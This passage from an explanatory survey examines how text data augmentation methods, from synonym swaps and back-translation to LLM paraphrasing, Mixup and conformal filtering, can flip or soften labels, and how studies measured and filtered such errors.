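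The second filter compares whole passages, using a sentence encoder to turn each into a single vector. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per item and found that the encoder scored wrong-sense synonyms as highly as right-sense ones, with antonyms close behind. Even when the replacements were random common words, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Two encoders fine-tuned on a sentence-similarity benchmark separated antonyms from synonyms better, but one of them still didn't distinguish word senses very well. Similarity scores reported for augmented data are therefore weak evidence that labels were preserved. Mayaleh and Mayaleh found an average similarity of 0.944 between film reviews and their EDA variants, but many labels could still have changed.

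The third filter was LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to the wrong form, as in "IBM to hires even more new workers". LanguageTool detected 0.97 errors per sentence in the altered sentences.

### From bad swaps to wrong labels

The 75% figure counts swaps that use the wrong sense of a word, and such a swap doesn't always change the label. The proportion could also differ for ordinary augmentation, because EDA picks swaps at random, while PWWS picks those that most mislead a classifier. Chiang and Lee also detected word senses automatically, with a crude method built into NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit. The method picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence, and when it picks the wrong one, a good synonym can count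 as a mismatch.

WordNet is also a strict standard. In the headline about the rocket, BERT's candidates for "team" included "company" and "firm". Both would suit the headline, but they would fall under "anything else" because WordNet does not list them as synonyms of "team". The candidates also included "weekend" and "ballot", so that category contains bad substitutes too, but no one had people rate it. Vladika et al. did ask people about substitutes, though only 21 of their own colleagues. Respondents chose ConCat's words in 44% of answers and the human-written words from a standard benchmark in 33%. WordNet can also be too lenient, since Chiang and Lee acknowledge that even a synonym with the right sense may sound wrong with the words around it.

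Replacing a word with a synonym can ruin a sentence without changing its topic. In an item about a poisoned Ukrainian politician, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and changed "his blood", which a scientist was analysing, to "his lineage", but the item still belongs in the world news category.

Vladika and colleagues ran a rough test of this by replacing a growing share of the words in 10,000 AG News items and training a recurrent network on each version. Accuracy was 88.4% with the original text. With ConCat, it was 87.4% when a quarter of the words were replaced, 86.2% when half were, and 83.0% when all were. Replacing all the words lowered the average similarity between original and rewritten items to 0.60. If the rewriting had made most of the labels wrong, accuracy could hardly have stayed that high on a task with four classes.

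Labels that depend on exact content are much more fragile, as the GloVe swaps in the children's answers showed.

### Choosing the word with the label in view

Kobayashi (2018) pre-trained a recurrent language model on Wikipedia to predict a missing word from the words on both sides. In "the actors are fantastic", the model can replace "actors" with "characters", "movies" or "songs", which are not synonyms but keep the sentence positive. It also proposes "bad" and "terrible" for "fantastic", so Kobayashi addressed this antonym problem by giving the model the sentence's label.

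Kobayashi therefore trained the model further on the labelled dataset, with the label y as an extra input. In place of p(w | S), the probability of word w given the surrounding words S, the model now estimates p(w | y, S). Bayes' rule shows what this does:

p(w | y, S) ∝ p(w | S) × p(y | w, S)

The last factor is the probability that the completed sentence has label y. Suppose "good" and "bad" fit the gap equally well, and the model has learned that the sentence is positive with probability 0.9 if the word is "good" and 0.1 if it is "bad". Under the label "positive", it will then pick "good" nine times as often as "bad", so label flips become rarer but still occur.

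In Kobayashi's example sentence, "the actors are fantastic", the model suggested replacing "fantastic" with "funny", "honest", "good" or "entertaining" when given the label "positive", and with "tired", "forgettable", "bad" or "dull" when given "negative". Its predictions for "actors" barely changed with the label. Given the negative label, it suggested "no" as one replacement for "the", producing "no actors are fantastic", so it had learned something about negation too.

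Wu and colleagues did the same with BERT. BERT normally adds a marker to each word to show which of two sentences it belongs to, and they replaced that marker with one for the label. They then masked one or two random words per sentence. Both papers tested their methods on the same six classification tasks, and average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Source of substitutes | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
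| --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| WordNet synonyms | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| Kobayashi's model, context only | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Kobayashi's model, context and label | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| BERT, context only | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| BERT, context and label | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Adding the label raised scores by 0.2 points with Kobayashi's model and by 0.6 to 0.8 with BERT. Switching to a better language model raised them more. Kobayashi calls the method's improvement "sometimes marginal". The label may add so little partly because most randomly chosen words, such as "actors", have no bearing on it.

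Wu and colleagues also showed that the label influences their model's output. When given the opposite label, the model changed "one of the worst films of the summer" to "one of the best films of the summer".

The factor that prevents flips, p(y | w, S), also has a drawback. The model learns it from the labelled data that the augmentation is meant to extend, so it favours words that it already associates with the class. If the positive reviews in a small dataset happen to mention French films more often than the negative ones, the model will tend to insert "French" into positive variants. These variants strengthen a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. The flip rate would not reveal this, because the variants' labels may all be correct.

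Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), in *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*, measured both sides of this trade-off with ten training examples per class. They used a separate classifier to check whether each variant still had its seed's label, and measured variety as the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words:

| Task | Label kept, EDA | Label kept, conditional BERT | Variety, EDA | Variety, conditional BERT |
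| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review sentiment | 95.0% | 96.3% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Voice-assistant requests | 97.1% | 97.9% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Question types | 87.2% | 92.2% | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Conditional BERT preserved labels more often and used fewer distinct words on all three tasks. The label preservation figures are probably too high for both methods, because Kumar and colleagues measured them with a classifier trained on the full training set, which included the seed examples. On film reviews, the classifier agreed with at least 95% of the variants' labels but classified only 91.9% of unseen reviews correctly.

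Conditioning also needs enough labelled data to learn what the label means, and Bayer and colleagues warn that with very little data, conditional BERT may stop preserving labels. They describe a remedy that keeps adjusting the language model while the classifier trains. It beat ordinary conditional BERT by 0.9 to 2.2 points on three small training sets.

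## Variants written by large language models

Swapping words leaves most of a seed text unchanged. Having a model rewrite the whole text gives more variety, but any part of the meaning can change. Researchers used translation software for this before they used LLMs.

### Back-translation

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) traces back-translation to machine translation research. The translation system determines the wording, so "the plot drags" in a review might become "the story is slow" after translation into German and back.

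The label stays correct only if both translations are good. Sapkota, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation*, point out that the method depends on the quality of the translation systems and is costly for rarer languages, which also tend to have the least labelled data. But a good translator often returns nearly the same sentence, which probably explains many of the duplicates mentioned earlier.

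An LLM replaces the two translations with a written instruction, which can ask for a paraphrase or for an entirely new text.

### Paraphrasing a seed

In the simplest design, the program asks the model to reword the seed and gives each answer the seed's label. The amount of rewording is hard to control. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o sometimes returned near-copies and sometimes rewrote too freely. The paraphrases were then filtered by how many characters and words they shared with the original. Such a filter removes both extremes, but it may well keep a paraphrase that has lost "not", because that paraphrase shares almost all its words and characters with the seed.

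Paraphrasing can also soften the tone. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 23,347 English sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions. They asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each one three times, with no instructions about style. Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes, without knowing which was which:

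| Class of the original | Paraphrases in the same class |
| --- | --- |
| Formal or polite | 87.1% |
| Informal | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | 37.9% |
| Taboo | 15.6% |

Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or polite. In a dataset that separates abusive posts from acceptable ones, these would be label flips, and a classifier trained on them with their original labels would learn that polite sentences are abusive. Some of the changes must come from ordinary disagreement between raters, but disagreement alone would not shift sentences so consistently towards the milder classes.

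Outside offensive language, LLM rewriting does not shift sentiment in a single direction. Abdulhai and colleagues found that LLM revisions of student essays increased positive wording by 37–54% and negative wording by 24–38%, while human edits typically changed any category of emotional wording by less than 5%. *CLEAR* (2025) measured how sentiment changed when Llama 3.1 rewrote arguments to improve them. Of 749 texts, 335 became over 20% more negative and 211 became over 20% more positive. These percentages exaggerate the drift, since even a tiny change in a nearly neutral text can exceed 20%. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found many paraphrases with large changes in sentiment that still scored high on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

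Rewriting can also drop details. In the *CLEAR* experiments, the rewritten arguments were shorter and contained far fewer premises, the statements that support a conclusion. A topic label would usually still be correct after such cuts, but a label for the quality of the argument might not. Some prompts encourage these cuts. For example, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several augmentation designs in *inversedMixup* and used a rewriting prompt that specified a "clear and concise" version.

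If the seed is a question, the model may respond to it instead of rephrasing it. Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023, turned "When is the bank open" into "Which bank do you mean?" The new text would keep the label for questions about opening hours, although it is not about them. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by telling GPT-4o mini to keep questions as questions. They also told it to avoid negations, which could be a problem when the seed asks which of four options is not true.

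### Generating a text from a class name

Label-conditioned generation can work without a seed example. Kong and colleagues' prompt gives the class name and the general topic and asks for one sentence. Because there is no seed label to copy, the label is correct only if the generated sentence fits the requested class.

An LLM may interpret a class name differently from the people who labelled the dataset. TREC, a dataset of question types, has a class named "Entity". When Kong and colleagues had an LLM assign TREC labels, they described this class as "specific named entities like objects, products, or organizations". But the class also includes "What do you call a newborn kangaroo?", whose answer, "joey", is a common noun. A model following that description would write questions about companies and brands, which would be labelled correctly but would leave out much of the class. Labels become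 wrong when the model's interpretation of a class includes texts that belong to another. For example, a request for a "Numeric" question could produce one that mentions a number but asks for a person.

Inoshita used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to compare writing variants from the class name with paraphrasing existing texts. On social-media comments with 13 emotion labels, the classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.557 with paraphrases and 0.522 with texts written from the class name. On a dataset with six emotions, paraphrases scored slightly lower (0.823 against 0.832), so starting from an existing text does not always help. These scores do not measure how many labels were wrong, because classifier performance also depends on the length of the texts and their spread across classes.

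*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) tests how much the class name matters. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote patent texts with and without the class name in its instructions, which kept the example texts in both cases. When trained on the texts written without the name, a classifier pre-trained on patents kept most of its score, but the score of another classifier, ModernBERT, fell to 0.029, or 5% of its score with the name. If both classifiers trained on the same texts, wrong labels alone can't explain the drop.

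The more details a prompt specifies, the more ways the generated text can fail to match it. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, an LLM asked for a review that is negative about the battery might write one that praises the battery and criticises the charger. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore adds a step that checks whether each requested aspect and sentiment appears in the text. For tasks that label every word, the LLM has to write the tags as well as the text, which *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) identifies as another source of label errors.

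### Editing a chosen attribute

Some methods prompt the model to change one property of a seed and keep the rest. Inoshita describes CoTAM, which does this through chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before the final text. For example, if told to make a negative hotel review positive, the model should reverse the overall verdict but keep the hotel and the complaints about parking, so the new text needs a positive label.

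When a model edits a sentence to change its label, the edit may be too weak, so that "The room was filthy" becomes "The room was a little dusty" and enters the training set as positive. The edit may also change another labelled attribute, such as the topic. Inoshita's benchmark uses a looser version of CoTAM, in which the model first reasons about what marks the seed's class and then writes another example. On the 13-emotion data it scored 0.560, almost the same as paraphrasing.

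### Writing for the classifier's mistakes

LLM2LLM, another method in the benchmark, trains a small classifier, finds the seeds the classifier gets wrong and prompts an LLM for more examples like them. This targets the classifier's weaknesses, but it also selects seeds that were mislabeled from the start.

Suppose 5% of the seeds in a two-class dataset are mislabelled, and a classifier that has not memorised them is right 90% of the time, whatever the stored label. It will disagree with the stored label on 4.5% of all seeds because the label is wrong, and on 9.5% because the classifier is wrong. About a third of its apparent mistakes are mislabelled seeds, and if these seeds are used as prompts, the LLM will write more texts like them with the same wrong label. Many of the other apparent mistakes lie close to the border between classes, where a small change of wording can change the correct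 label.

Inoshita mentions reported gains of up to 52.6% for this method when training data is extremely scarce. With 5,000 seeds and 28 emotion labels, however, its macro F1 was 0.203, the lowest of the six LLM methods but above the 0.182 obtained without augmentation. Copied label errors could explain the low score, but Inoshita did not test this.

### Mixing several examples

Mixup, which began in image recognition, makes a new example by averaging two old ones and their labels. In text, the averaging happens on the vectors h that a classifier computes for two seeds:

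h̃ = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Mixing a location question and a number question with λ = 0.5 produces a vector halfway between theirs and a label that is half "Location" and half "Numeric". People can't read the vector, so it is hard to notice when the label doesn't match it.

Kong and colleagues' method, inversedMixup, turns the mixed vector back into a sentence. They first trained a small network, the adaptor, to convert the classifier's vectors into a form that an LLM accepts as input, using unlabelled text that the LLM had to reconstruct. They then refined the adaptor and the classifier on the labelled seeds. Finally, they mixed pairs of vectors and had the LLM write out each result. These are some of their examples from TREC:

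| λ | First seed | Second seed | Sentence from the mixture | Class of the new sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | What state did the Battle of Bighorn take place in? (Location) | What do you call a newborn kangaroo? (Entity) | What is the name of a four-legged animal in north america? | Entity |
| 0.5 | What is the Milky Way? (Description) | What year was Mercury discovered? (Numeric) | What is the name of this planet? | Entity |
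| 0.9 | What U.S. state's motto is "Live free or Die"? (Location) | How old was Elvis Presley when he died? (Numeric) | What is the motto of the United States air force? | Description |

This mismatch is called manifold intrusion, because the mixed example falls in a region that belongs to some class but has a label that doesn't reflect it. Kong and colleagues call the intrusion "inside" when the new sentence belongs to one of the two original classes, as in the first row, and "outside" when it belongs to another class, as in the other two. They had GPT-4o check 100 generated TREC sentences and found that intrusion became less common as one seed increasingly dominated the mixture.

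Inside intrusion seems almost unavoidable on a task like this, because a clear question usually calls for one kind of answer. A label that is half "Location" and half "Entity" will therefore be wrong for nearly any well-formed sentence. Kong and colleagues dropped the mixed label for this reason and had the LLM assign a single class to each finished sentence, which gave better accuracy than mixed labels at every value of λ they tried.

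An ordinary prompt can also ask an LLM to combine two sentences. With five labelled examples per class and variants written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy in per cent was:

| Training data | Yahoo questions | TREC | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds only | 58.9 | 59.2 | 80.7 |
| With LLM rewrites | 60.6 | 57.7 | 80.1 |
| With LLM texts from the class name | 60.4 | 56.3 | 80.9 |
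| With LLM mixtures of two sentences | 57.5 | 59.0 | 73.9 |
| With ordinary Mixup | 61.1 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| With inversedMixup | 62.0 | 61.4 | 83.4 |

The TREC results had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points between runs, so the differences there mean little. The drop of nearly 7 points on AG News is easier to explain, because a sentence that combines a football report with a bank merger doesn't clearly belong to any one of the four news categories.

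Mixing examples within one class should avoid this problem. CIEGAD, also in Inoshita's benchmark, gives the LLM several seed examples from the same cluster of a class and asks for texts that lie between them or a little beyond them. An LLM judge then discards poor results. Texts beyond the cluster could still cross into another class. CIEGAD scored 0.521 on the 13-emotion data, below paraphrasing.

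### Refusals

A model sometimes refuses to write a variant. Lunardi and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 multiple-choice questions, typically because of explicit language. That is about 0.06%, although the paper gives the share as less than 0.0004%. The number 31 is also doubtful, since the paper's counts for the individual benchmarks add up to only 13 refusals among 52,966 questions, but refusals were very rare on either count.

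Refusals are likely to be more common where the text is offensive. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment, the same model refused 232 of 70,041 requests, or 0.33%. Softening of the text was a far bigger problem even there. But refusals fall mostly on the most extreme texts, so a hate-speech dataset would lose variants of its worst examples, and the augmented class would be milder than the real one. A program that doesn't detect refusals would also store "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as an example of hate speech.

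### How often ChatGPT's paraphrases were valid

In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated an earlier study using ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, in place of paid workers. The earlier study had three seed texts for each of ten banking intents, meaning things a user might want, such as finding a branch or checking a balance. Cegin and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same seeds with a plain request to rephrase them. They collected 5,850 texts and kept 5,170 after removing blanks and duplicates.

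One of the researchers read every paraphrase next to its seed and found none that changed the meaning or the intent. About 5% had an odd style, usually because they were too formal. Falcon-40B did much worse on the same task. After duplicates were removed, 23.4% of its paraphrases were invalid, including remarks about being an AI and replies to the seed.

No errors in 5,170 is surprisingly good, given how often the *Myanmar XNLI* annotators disagreed with the labels of unedited texts. Banking intents are easier to judge than entailment, but a single reader who can see the seed is also likely to accept anything plausible. One of ChatGPT's odd paraphrases for the opening-hours intent was "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" Staff usually arrive before the doors open, so this is a different question, but the opening-hours label would still be correct. This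 suggests that the figure is more believable for labels than for meaning.

The researchers then made paraphrases for five other intent datasets, trained BERT on them, and tested it on the parts of the datasets that had not supplied seeds. BERT scored 2.6 to 8.2 points higher with ChatGPT's paraphrases than with human ones on three datasets, and the scores were within 0.3 points of each other on the other two. This compares two sources of paraphrases, so it doesn't show how much either improved on training without them.

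### Prompts that push for diversity

A follow-up study by Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, took three techniques from crowdsourcing and added them to the plain prompt:

- **Taboo words:** the prompt forbids three words that are especially typical of the class.
- **Chaining:** the most unusual paraphrases from the first round become the seeds for the second.
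- **Hints:** the prompt shows the model some of its own unusual paraphrases of the seed as examples.

Five LLMs, from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to GPT-4, paraphrased texts from six datasets of news, intents and graded reviews. The researchers removed blank and malformed texts, which reached about 5% of GPT-4's output, mostly with chaining. They then checked half of the remaining data by hand and reported no invalid paraphrases from any of the three techniques.

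With a fine-tuned Mistral classifier, hints gave significantly better accuracy than the plain prompt in 14 of the 30 combinations of LLM and dataset, and never significantly worse. Taboo words raised accuracy in nine combinations and lowered it in two. With BERT, few differences were significant, and taboo words lowered accuracy more often than they raised it. Chaining seldom made a difference. Greater diversity did not predict higher accuracy, since taboo words produced the most varied vocabulary but hints produced the best classifiers.

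### Whether diversity costs validity

The 2024 study found no such drawback, but it was a weak test because taboo words increased the number of distinct words by only about 2% to 10%. The increase occurred in every combination but was not statistically significant.

There is a little evidence that forbidding words leads weaker models to produce more invalid paraphrases. In the 2023 experiments, Falcon's share of invalid paraphrases rose from 23.4% to 26.9% when the data included prompts with taboo words. ChatGPT's paraphrases stayed valid, but 9% of them used a forbidden word when three words were forbidden, and 17% did when six were. Forbidding the words most typical of a class removes the clearest evidence for the label, which may be why some paraphrases became so roundabout. Chaining has a different risk, because any change of meaning in the first paraphrase carries over to those written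 from it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, trained an LLM to write paraphrases that differ more from the original. For each sentence in a paraphrase dataset, they took five paraphrases, measured each one's distance from the original in an embedding space, and trained the model to prefer the farthest over the nearest. When augmenting a dataset, their program again keeps only the most distant outputs.

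A paraphrase that has changed the label may well be among the most distant. If 4% of an LLM's paraphrases have the wrong label, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. The flip rate would then rise from 4% to 18% if the program always chose a paraphrase with the wrong label when there was one. In practice the rise would be smaller, because embeddings often place sentences with opposite meanings close together. As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues checked how far the average position of each class moved after augmentation, but a few flipped variants would barely move an average.

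### Newer models

Most of these measurements come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or open models with about 8 billion parameters, which were far behind the best models by late 2026. Stronger models probably answer questions by mistake much less often than Falcon did. They may not stop softening the text, though, because Ferrara and colleagues attribute that to alignment training. Even a stronger model can't follow a labelling guide that the prompt leaves out.

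Recent work still checks LLM-generated variants. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to paraphrase survey-style questions and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to check that the original answer options still fitted each paraphrase. For four questions, fewer than five paraphrases passed, and the researchers wrote the missing ones by hand. Qwen3-8B may have wrongly rejected some of the paraphrases for these questions.

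In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), native speakers of several languages checked 90 paraphrases of sentences expressing stereotypes and accepted between 91.2% and 97.5% of them, depending on the language. The paraphrases came from a whole augmentation pipeline, so these rates do not isolate the model's error rate. The speakers also judged meaning, not labels.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used paraphrases written by Claude Opus 4.6 and checked by native speakers of English, Russian and Serbian. The speakers received $125 to $200 per 200 sentence pairs, or roughly 60 cents to a dollar per pair. Generating paraphrases costs far less than having people check them. In 2023, Cegin and colleagues paid about $2.50 for 26,273 ChatGPT paraphrases.

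## Finding and removing variants with wrong labels

Most augmentation programs check variants with software, which should look for wrong labels first. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared how different errors in training data affect several models, including a small one called Qwen2. Flipping 40% of the labels in a sentiment task cut Qwen2's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%, while adding typing errors to 40% of the texts left it at 94.2%. A fluency filter like Wang's therefore targets the less harmful errors.

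### Reading a sample

The simplest check is to draw variants at random, hide their stored labels, have people label them by the task's guidelines, and count the mismatches. The sample should include some unedited texts to measure how often people disagree with the stored labels even when the text hasn't changed.

If the flip rate is f, a sample of n variants contains no flips with probability (1 − f)^n. For f = 3% and n = 100 this is about 5%, so a sample of 100 with no flips is still compatible with a flip rate of nearly 3%. Ruling out a flip rate of 1% takes about 300 variants with no flips, which would cost $180 to $300 to check at the 60 cents to a dollar per pair mentioned earlier. Sampling estimates the flip rate but leaves most of the wrong labels in place. If a sample of 100 from 10,000 variants contains three wrong labels, those three can be fixed, but roughly 300 others remain.

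### Similarity to the seed or the class

Comparing each variant with its seed using a sentence encoder takes very little compute, but it has the same weakness that appeared in the tests on synonym swaps.

A program can also compare a variant with the real examples of its class, which works even if the variant has no seed. Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, had an LLM write three times as many texts as they needed and kept those closest to a real example. With this filter, macro F1 was 1.75 points higher on average than without augmentation. Much of that gain may come from the LLM's texts rather than the filter. In their named entity experiments, unfiltered texts added 8.4 points. Filtering added a further 0.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

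Filtering by distance can catch a text that has moved into another class's region, but not when those regions are very small. On a dataset with 77 banking intents, distance filtering scored a point lower than simple oversampling. A stricter filter that combined two criteria rejected every candidate in six of nine named entity experiments. Schindler and Ruz explain that strict filters leave only near-copies of existing data.

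### Confidence of a classifier trained on the seeds

In *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the seeds to filter generated sentences. They separately fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write a sentence for a given class, and used it to write ten times as many sentences as they wanted. They discarded each sentence that the classifier put in a different class, ranked the rest by the classifier's confidence, and kept the highest-ranked ones, up to the number they wanted.

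Filtering variants with a classifier trained on the original examples takes little more computation than training one extra small model. But the method was aimed at datasets with as few as five examples per class, and a classifier trained on so little data makes many mistakes. It will reject correctly labelled sentences that are unlike its training examples and accept wrongly labelled ones that contain familiar words.

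### Entailment models

A model trained for natural language inference can also filter paraphrases. A program can run the model in both directions and keep a paraphrase only if it and the original sentence entail each other. A good model will classify "The film was good" and "The film was not good" as contradictory, while a comparison of their embeddings may not reveal the difference. The check takes two passes through a medium-sized model per variant.

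An entailment check compares meaning, so it makes mistakes when a variant's meaning changes but its correct label doesn't, or the reverse. It would reject the complaint with the swapped company name, and it might accept a polite paraphrase of an insult. For variants without a seed, the program can turn the label into a sentence, such as "This review is positive", and check whether the text entails it. The result depends on how well that sentence describes the class.

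### LLM judges

An LLM judge can either choose a label from a list without seeing the stored one or rate how well the stored label fits. Hiding the stored label seems safer, as it does with human readers.

LLM judges miss many bad examples even with a strict cutoff. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and dropped every pair that scored below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed, and shrank the two datasets by 26% and 32%.

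Judges also reject correctly labeled data. *PADMÉ* (2026) built synthetic pairs for testing programs that grade AI agents, passed them through successive filters, and compared the labels with the majority vote of three people. The filters raised the share of valid labels from 73.3% to 84.6%. But of ten pairs that the second filter had rejected, eight had valid labels. This suggests that the filter rejected mostly valid pairs, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

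### Reading a label-consistency table

*Transplant Then Regenerate* used a judge to compare several augmentation methods. Its own method, LMTransplant, has an LLM write a sentence to come before the seed and one to come after it, and then write a replacement for the seed that fits between them. The judge saw each text with a list of label names and picked one. It agreed with the stored label this often, in per cent:

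| Texts | Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | Question types (TREC) | Voice-assistant requests (SNIPS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original seeds | 95.0 | 67.5 | 95.4 |
| Further real examples | 93.6 | 70.4 | 93.3 |
| EDA | 92.8 | 61.9 | 91.0 |
| Back-translation | 89.8 | 63.3 | 91.2 |
| LLM rephrasing (AugGPT) | 93.1 | 67.7 | 94.3 |
| LLM mixing of examples (GPT3Mix) | 97.1 | 64.1 | 96.9 |
| LMTransplant, preceding sentence first | 96.6 | 72.8 | 91.6 |

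The judge disagreed with 32.5% of TREC's own labels, so EDA's 61.9% on that dataset does not mean that 38% of its labels are wrong. The judge saw only class names such as "Entity", and as the kangaroo question showed, it is hard to tell from that name what the class contains. Better instructions and better models help. In *PromptMix*, Sahu, Vechtomova and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 short class descriptions and a few examples, and it classified 74.4% of TREC test questions correctly. GPT-4 classified 88.2% correctly.

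The drop in score from the originals to the variants is therefore more informative than the variants' score itself. For EDA, the drop is 2.2 points on SST-2 and 5.6 on TREC. Both are probably too small, because the published scores seem to include the original seeds as well as the variants. Ten runs with 20 SST-2 seeds and three variants per seed make 600 variants, but 92.75% of 600 is 556.5, which is not a whole number. Most of the published percentages fit a total of 800 texts, which would be the 600 variants plus the 200 seeds, and the TREC and SNIPS columns show the same pattern. If so, EDA's variants alone scored about 92.0% on SST-2 and 60.1% on TREC, and the drops are 3.0 and 7.4 points.

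A drop still understates the flip rate when the judge is weak. If the judge agrees with a share a of correct labels and, on flipped texts, picks the outdated label with probability b, its agreement on variants is

v = (1 − f)a + fb,  so  f = (a − v) / (a − b)

For SST-2, a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, which gives a flip rate of about 3%. For TREC, a is 0.675. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the five other classes, b is 0.065 and the flip rate is about 12%. These rates are close to those from Kumar and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, which disagreed with 5.0% of EDA's labels on film reviews and 12.8% on question types. The calculation assumes that the judge is as accurate on variants as on originals. It may well be less accurate on EDA's broken sentences, so the true flip rates could be lower.

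Small differences between methods mean little here, since even real examples with human labels scored 1.4 points below the seeds on SST-2 and 2.9 above them on TREC. Back-translation fell further on SST-2, to 89.8%. Such a drop can happen when back-translation changes a sentence's meaning, as when it turned a film reviewer's "thrill ride" into an "alarming ride".

Some LLM variants scored higher than the originals. LMTransplant's prompt includes the label, so the LLM tends to write a typical member of the class, which another LLM can easily classify. For the seed "How big is our galaxy in diameter?", LMTransplant produced a question about the "approximate number of stars" in the Milky Way, which almost anyone would label "Numeric". Real datasets also contain awkward questions and some wrong labels, which lower the originals' score.

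High consistency does not prove that the texts are useful for training, since a program that wrote "I loved this film" a thousand times would score close to 100%. In the same paper's results on TREC, the judge's label matched the assigned label for 72.8% of LMTransplant's texts and 70.4% of additional real examples. But a classifier trained with the real examples reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for one trained with LMTransplant's texts.

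### Conformal filtering

Any judge that gives scores needs a cut-off, and most people pick one by guesswork. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets such limits from a sample of checked cases. Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering with Confidence*, used it to decide how far to trust a cheap judge. One of their datasets has 853 descriptions of symptoms, each labelled with one of 22 diagnoses. GPT-4.1 nano extended each description with five new sentences, and each sentence became a candidate with the original diagnosis as its label. The filter works as follows:

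1. A cheap judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores all 4,265 candidates from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the diagnosis.
2. A stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scores the 500 candidates that come from 100 randomly chosen seeds. A candidate is bad if the stronger judge gives it less than 0.5.
3. For each of these 100 seeds, the program finds the lowest cut-off on the cheap score that lets through at most ρ bad candidates.
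4. From these 100 cut-offs it derives one that is strict enough for a chosen share, 1 − α, of seeds. With α = 0.1, the simplest version takes the 91st smallest.
5. For every other seed, it keeps the candidates whose cheap score reaches the cut-off.

Suppose a weaker scorer gives a seed's five candidates scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the stronger judge rejects only the one with 0.7. If ρ = 0, the cut-off must lie just above 0.7, so only the candidates with 0.9 and 0.8 pass. If ρ = 1, all five can pass.

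The guarantee for a new seed is

P( number of bad candidates kept ≤ ρ ) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the calibration seeds and the new seeds to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no special order. Calibrating on symptom descriptions from one hospital and filtering descriptions from another could violate this assumption. The probability is also an average over seeds, so the guarantee could still hold even if the filter often failed on rare diseases. Wu, Jeong and colleagues therefore use a version that adapts the cut-off to each seed by giving more weight to similar calibration seeds. Its guarantee is approximate, with a gap that can be estimated.

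"Bad" means bad according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so if that model wrongly approves a certain kind of text, the calibrated filter may approve it too. The guarantee also limits the number of bad candidates per seed, not the flip rate. With ρ = 1, one of a seed's two kept candidates could be wrong. A filter that rejects every candidate also satisfies the guarantee.

The paper tests the adaptive filter on the diagnoses, the topics of statistics abstracts, and emotions in Twitter messages, using a small BERT-type classifier and 20 repetitions. The filter raised precision, recall and F1 by up to 3 points over no augmentation. Adding all the candidates without a filter helped on the diagnoses but not on the other two tasks. The paper's headline gain of up to 40 points comes from a table of thyroid patients, where F1 rose from 0.14 without augmentation to 0.54 with the filter, but unfiltered synthetic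 records also raised it to 0.50.

Filtering made the text slightly less varied. On the diagnoses, Shannon entropy, which measures variety, was 8.52 without a filter and 8.02 with the conformal filter, compared with 6.92 for the original data. The gains also depended on asking GPT-4.1 nano for highly varied output. At a low temperature, which makes output less random, the model produced much more uniform sentences and the filter had little to remove.

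### Correcting labels and softening them

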